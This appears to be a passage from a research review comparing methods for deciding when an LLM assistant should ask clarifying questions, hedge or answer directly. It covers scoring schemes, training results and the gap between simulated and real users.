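Herlihy and colleagues distinguish five kinds of response: refusals, direct answers, hedges (several answers, each depending on something unknown), clarifications (up to three questions) and interrogations (more than three). GPT-4 usually answered directly, even when a request left out critical details.

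Researchers simulated users who wanted films that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. GPT-4 opened with a direct answer, a hedge or questions, and another language model answered the questions as the user. Each film's score was the share of the user's requirements it met, and each reply's score was its films' average. Opening with questions scored zero on the first turn but much higher than the other openings on the second, especially when the request had revealed little. Hedges scored lower than direct answers.

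The averaging undervalues hedges. If a slate offers flights A and B, every user can pick a flight worth 10, but the slate scores only 6, the average value of the two flights to that user. At p = 0.8, booking A is worth 8.4, so this scoring would rank the booking above the slate. The film experiment is therefore poor evidence against slates. Clarifications were also the shortest opening replies, but that measure left out the user's answer and the recommendations that followed.

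The researchers then built a policy that picks the type of reply. For a new request, it finds the five most similar past requests and averages the final scores that each type of reply led to. If questions averaged 0.8 on those requests and direct answers 0.5, the policy would have GPT-4 ask a question. The policy beat GPT-4's default behaviour, most clearly on requests with the least detail, and slightly beat a fixed prompt telling GPT-4 to ask about important missing factors. It could also choose a hedge, but its reward was the same average over films, with no deduction for making the user answer questions or read long replies.

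### Scoring a reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed how replies are rated. Their training data list several acceptable answers to a factual question, and they treat each answer as the one a different user expects. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated user replies to each question, and the model then gives a final answer. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and a direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately. If the scores tie, the direct answer ranks higher. The model then learns from pairs of replies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

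If one user cares about price and the other about duration, booking A satisfies only one of them while asking satisfies both, so the model would learn to ask. If a flight that suits both is available, booking it ties with asking, and the model would learn to book. These results match the shared-action test. But the method barely penalizes questions and counts each listed answer once, however few people want it, so a model trained this way would also learn to ask at p = 0.99.

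The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 questions. The scores below, out of 100, measure the overlap between the models' answers and the answers users expected.

| Version | Replies per request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the outcome a turn later | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
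| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the outcome | About 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring clarifying questions by their outcome rather than as single replies added four to six points, which supports Herlihy and colleagues' conjecture. Learning when to ask proved harder. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose when to ask and 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random.

Asking questions also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous requests, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that questions help a model recover correct answers in general. The gain could also have come from hints given by the simulated user, who knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer.

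Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They score a whole conversation as

reward = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The score includes the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the user reads and writes, weighted by λ, and a language model's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average score over simulated continuations of the conversation, in which GPT-4o mini plays the user.

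In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. The other asks which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Neither reply earned a task score at first, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When scored two or three turns later, the question did much better, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

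Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained version that did best on mathematics solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 11%. Its conversations were also shorter.

The user study is stronger evidence. The researchers had 201 people write a document, such as a blog post, with one of three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Participants also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the version prompted to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions. However, the researchers paid participants and required at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many people would have quit when asked a question.

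The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, up from 16% and 10% before training. The interactivity score may contribute to the needless questions, because it can reward an engaging question that doesn't improve the result.

### Estimating whether a question would help

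Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, leave the model unchanged and use its own guesses about what users mean to decide when to ask. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model writes a clarifying question about whether the user means awards won or nominations. The model then plays the user and answers that question ten times, and a second model groups replies with the same meaning. Here 80% of the replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk", 60% meant part of a car and 40% a storage box, which gives 0.97 bits. If the assistant could ask about only one of these requests, it would ask about the translation because its entropy is higher.

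The INTENT-SIM method measures how much the user's possible intentions vary, because a model's answers can vary even when the intention is clear. For example, a model that lacks information on how many awards Houston won may give ten different numbers, and a clarifying question won't supply the missing fact.

INTENT-SIM is meant to rank answers that clarification would improve above those it wouldn't. It did this more often than the other methods tested in four of six combinations of task and model, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. With GPT-3, using INTENT-SIM to choose 30% of factual questions to ask about brought 49% of the gain from asking about all of them. Choosing questions by the spread of GPT-3's answers worked equally well.

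The simulated replies also depend on the model's predictions about users in general. If it predicts that nearly everyone wants a cheap flight, the entropy will be low even for a user who has always paid more for a faster one. Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes, as the earlier comparison of information gain and EVOI showed.

### Training a separate chooser

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, train a model to decide whether to ask or answer, with a penalty for each question. In their shopping task, a user mentions an item such as "that jacket", and the assistant sees a list of items the user could mean. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The assistant can ask up to three questions and loses 0.1 points for each. If its best guess is right with probability q, answering is worth 2q − 1 on average. Asking a question that settles the matter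 is worth 0.9, so asking is better when q is below 0.95. In the flight table, where a wrong choice between A and B loses 8 points, the equivalent penalty per question would be 0.4 points.

In the BACE method, a language model writes one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. A program keeps track of which items still fit the user's replies. A small trained model then estimates the value of asking the question and of giving the answer, and picks the option with the higher value.

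In one episode, the user asked about the sizes of a grey jacket, and eight items were possible. The assistant asked about the brand, which left five, and then whether the jacket was on the left or the right, which left two. Guessing then would have been worth 0 on average, while asking another question would have been worth 0.9. The chooser asked whether the jacket was in the top or bottom half of the scene, which left one item, and the assistant answered correctly, scoring 0.7 in total. Two standard reinforcement learning methods guessed wrongly with two items left, for a total of −1.2.

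| Method | Average reward over 2,483 test episodes |
|---|---|
| Original model, without instructions to ask | 0.486 |
| Original model, told never to ask | 0.584 |
| ArCHer (reinforcement learning) | 0.918 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.926 |
| Imitation of an ideal questioner | 0.938 |
| BACE | 0.940 |

The original model asked a question in 52% of the episodes that needed none, but few of its questions were attempts to clarify. In a smaller set of episodes, 368 of its opening replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, and only six asked which item the user meant.

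BACE barely improved on imitation, and the model that writes BACE's questions and answers was itself trained by imitation. More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed a rule that a programmer could have written by hand, which was to ask while more than one item remained. The rule works here because each item requires a different answer, but with flights it would cause needless questions whenever one flight was best for everyone.

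Choosing well when to ask doesn't make up for asking poor questions. In an episode with 39 possible items, BACE asked three questions, including a repeat, which left ten items, and then guessed wrong.

### Checking what the model can answer

A question is also useless if the model can't act on the reply. *What Is a Clarification?* addresses this with a method called CircleCLAR. Asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model might list Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson. It then writes a more specific question for each name, such as who voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and answers it several times. Holloway stays on the list if the model reliably gives his name in response to that question. The model declines to answer if the list is empty, answers if one name remains and asks if there are more.

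In most of the paper's tests, this rule chose among the three responses more accurately than a model that was only instructed to decide. But a model can confidently repeat the same factual error, so wrong answers can pass the check. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each reading is or how much a question inconveniences the user. By the time the model asks, it already has an answer for each reading and could give both names in one sentence, but the rule doesn't include that option.

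*Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that separates the decision to ask from the coding, without training a model. One part looks for missing information and another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system resolved 69.4% of software tasks with details removed, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. On a different benchmark, with a limit of five questions, CONTRA's own method identified necessary questions more accurately with all four agents tested.

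### Simulated users and real ones

The training methods above rely on simulated users who answer willingly, keep to one goal and lose no time by answering. Real users sometimes answer wrongly or give up. In the earlier example at p = 0.7, booking A was better than asking if more than 24% of users left, but an assistant trained on users who never leave would still ask.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.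 GPT-4o mini, which played the user in CollabLLM's training, scored 72.1. The participants were following written instructions, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from simulators even more.

Other comparisons also find that simulated users behave differently from real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite expressions in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real people. *TRACER* (2026) describes real customer-service users as terse and slow to reveal information, while simulators tend to say too much. Simulators that volunteer too much could also make questions look less useful than they are, because they leave the model little to ask about.

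A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still react wrongly to what the assistant does. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined how users respond when an assistant challenges a position they have stated. The rate of pushback changed far less in its main GPT simulator than in real users, though three other simulators came closer. A similar fault would matter for clarifying questions, because a simulated user that answers good and irritating questions with equal patience gives the assistant no feedback for telling them apart.

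Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of user simulator affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and asked 283 people to compare the results. The copy trained with a language model playing the user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

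Giving role-playing simulators personality traits, such as impatience, helped on a benchmark of real requests but did not close the gap. Using larger role-playing models did not help. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of coding models, bases its simulated users' personas on real interactions. This may make them more varied, but Suh and colleagues' results suggest that personas are only a partial remedy.

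CollabLLM did improve people's experience, even though it was trained with a model playing the user. Its participants spent a whole session on one document, and its reward included a comparison with a finished piece of work, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Gains from training with role-played users can carry over to real people, but a developer has to test whether they have.

### One cost for all three responses

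None of these methods trains a model to choose among answering, hedging and asking against a single cost measured on real users.

| Method | Possible responses | Charge for a question | Charge for reading several options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herlihy and colleagues | All three, and refusing | None | None, but irrelevant options lower the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer or ask | Loses ties only | No such response |
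| CollabLLM | Any text | Tokens, at a weight the researchers chose | The same |
| INTENT-SIM | Answer or ask | A limit on how often it may ask | No such response |
| BACE | Answer or ask | 0.1, an assumed value | No such response |
| CircleCLAR | Answer, ask or decline | None | No such response |

CollabLLM comes closest to training a model to choose among answering, hedging and asking, because its replies can contain several options and it penalizes reading and writing in the same unit, tokens. But the penalty is capped at 1, and a token count doesn't capture whether users lose their train of thought or leave. Better estimates of p, such as those from training on an ideal assistant's guesses, would not account for these effects.

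Herlihy and colleagues designed their policy to learn from users' ratings of whole conversations, although their experiment used simulated scores instead. A user's rating can reflect the effort of reading and replying as well as the result. To train the policy on real conversations, a developer would have to choose the type of reply at random in some of them, because the logs of a model that seldom asks contain few questions to learn from. Users who abandon a conversation often give no rating, so the developer would have to count them separately. Ratings would also not reflect any mistake that the user had not yet noticed.
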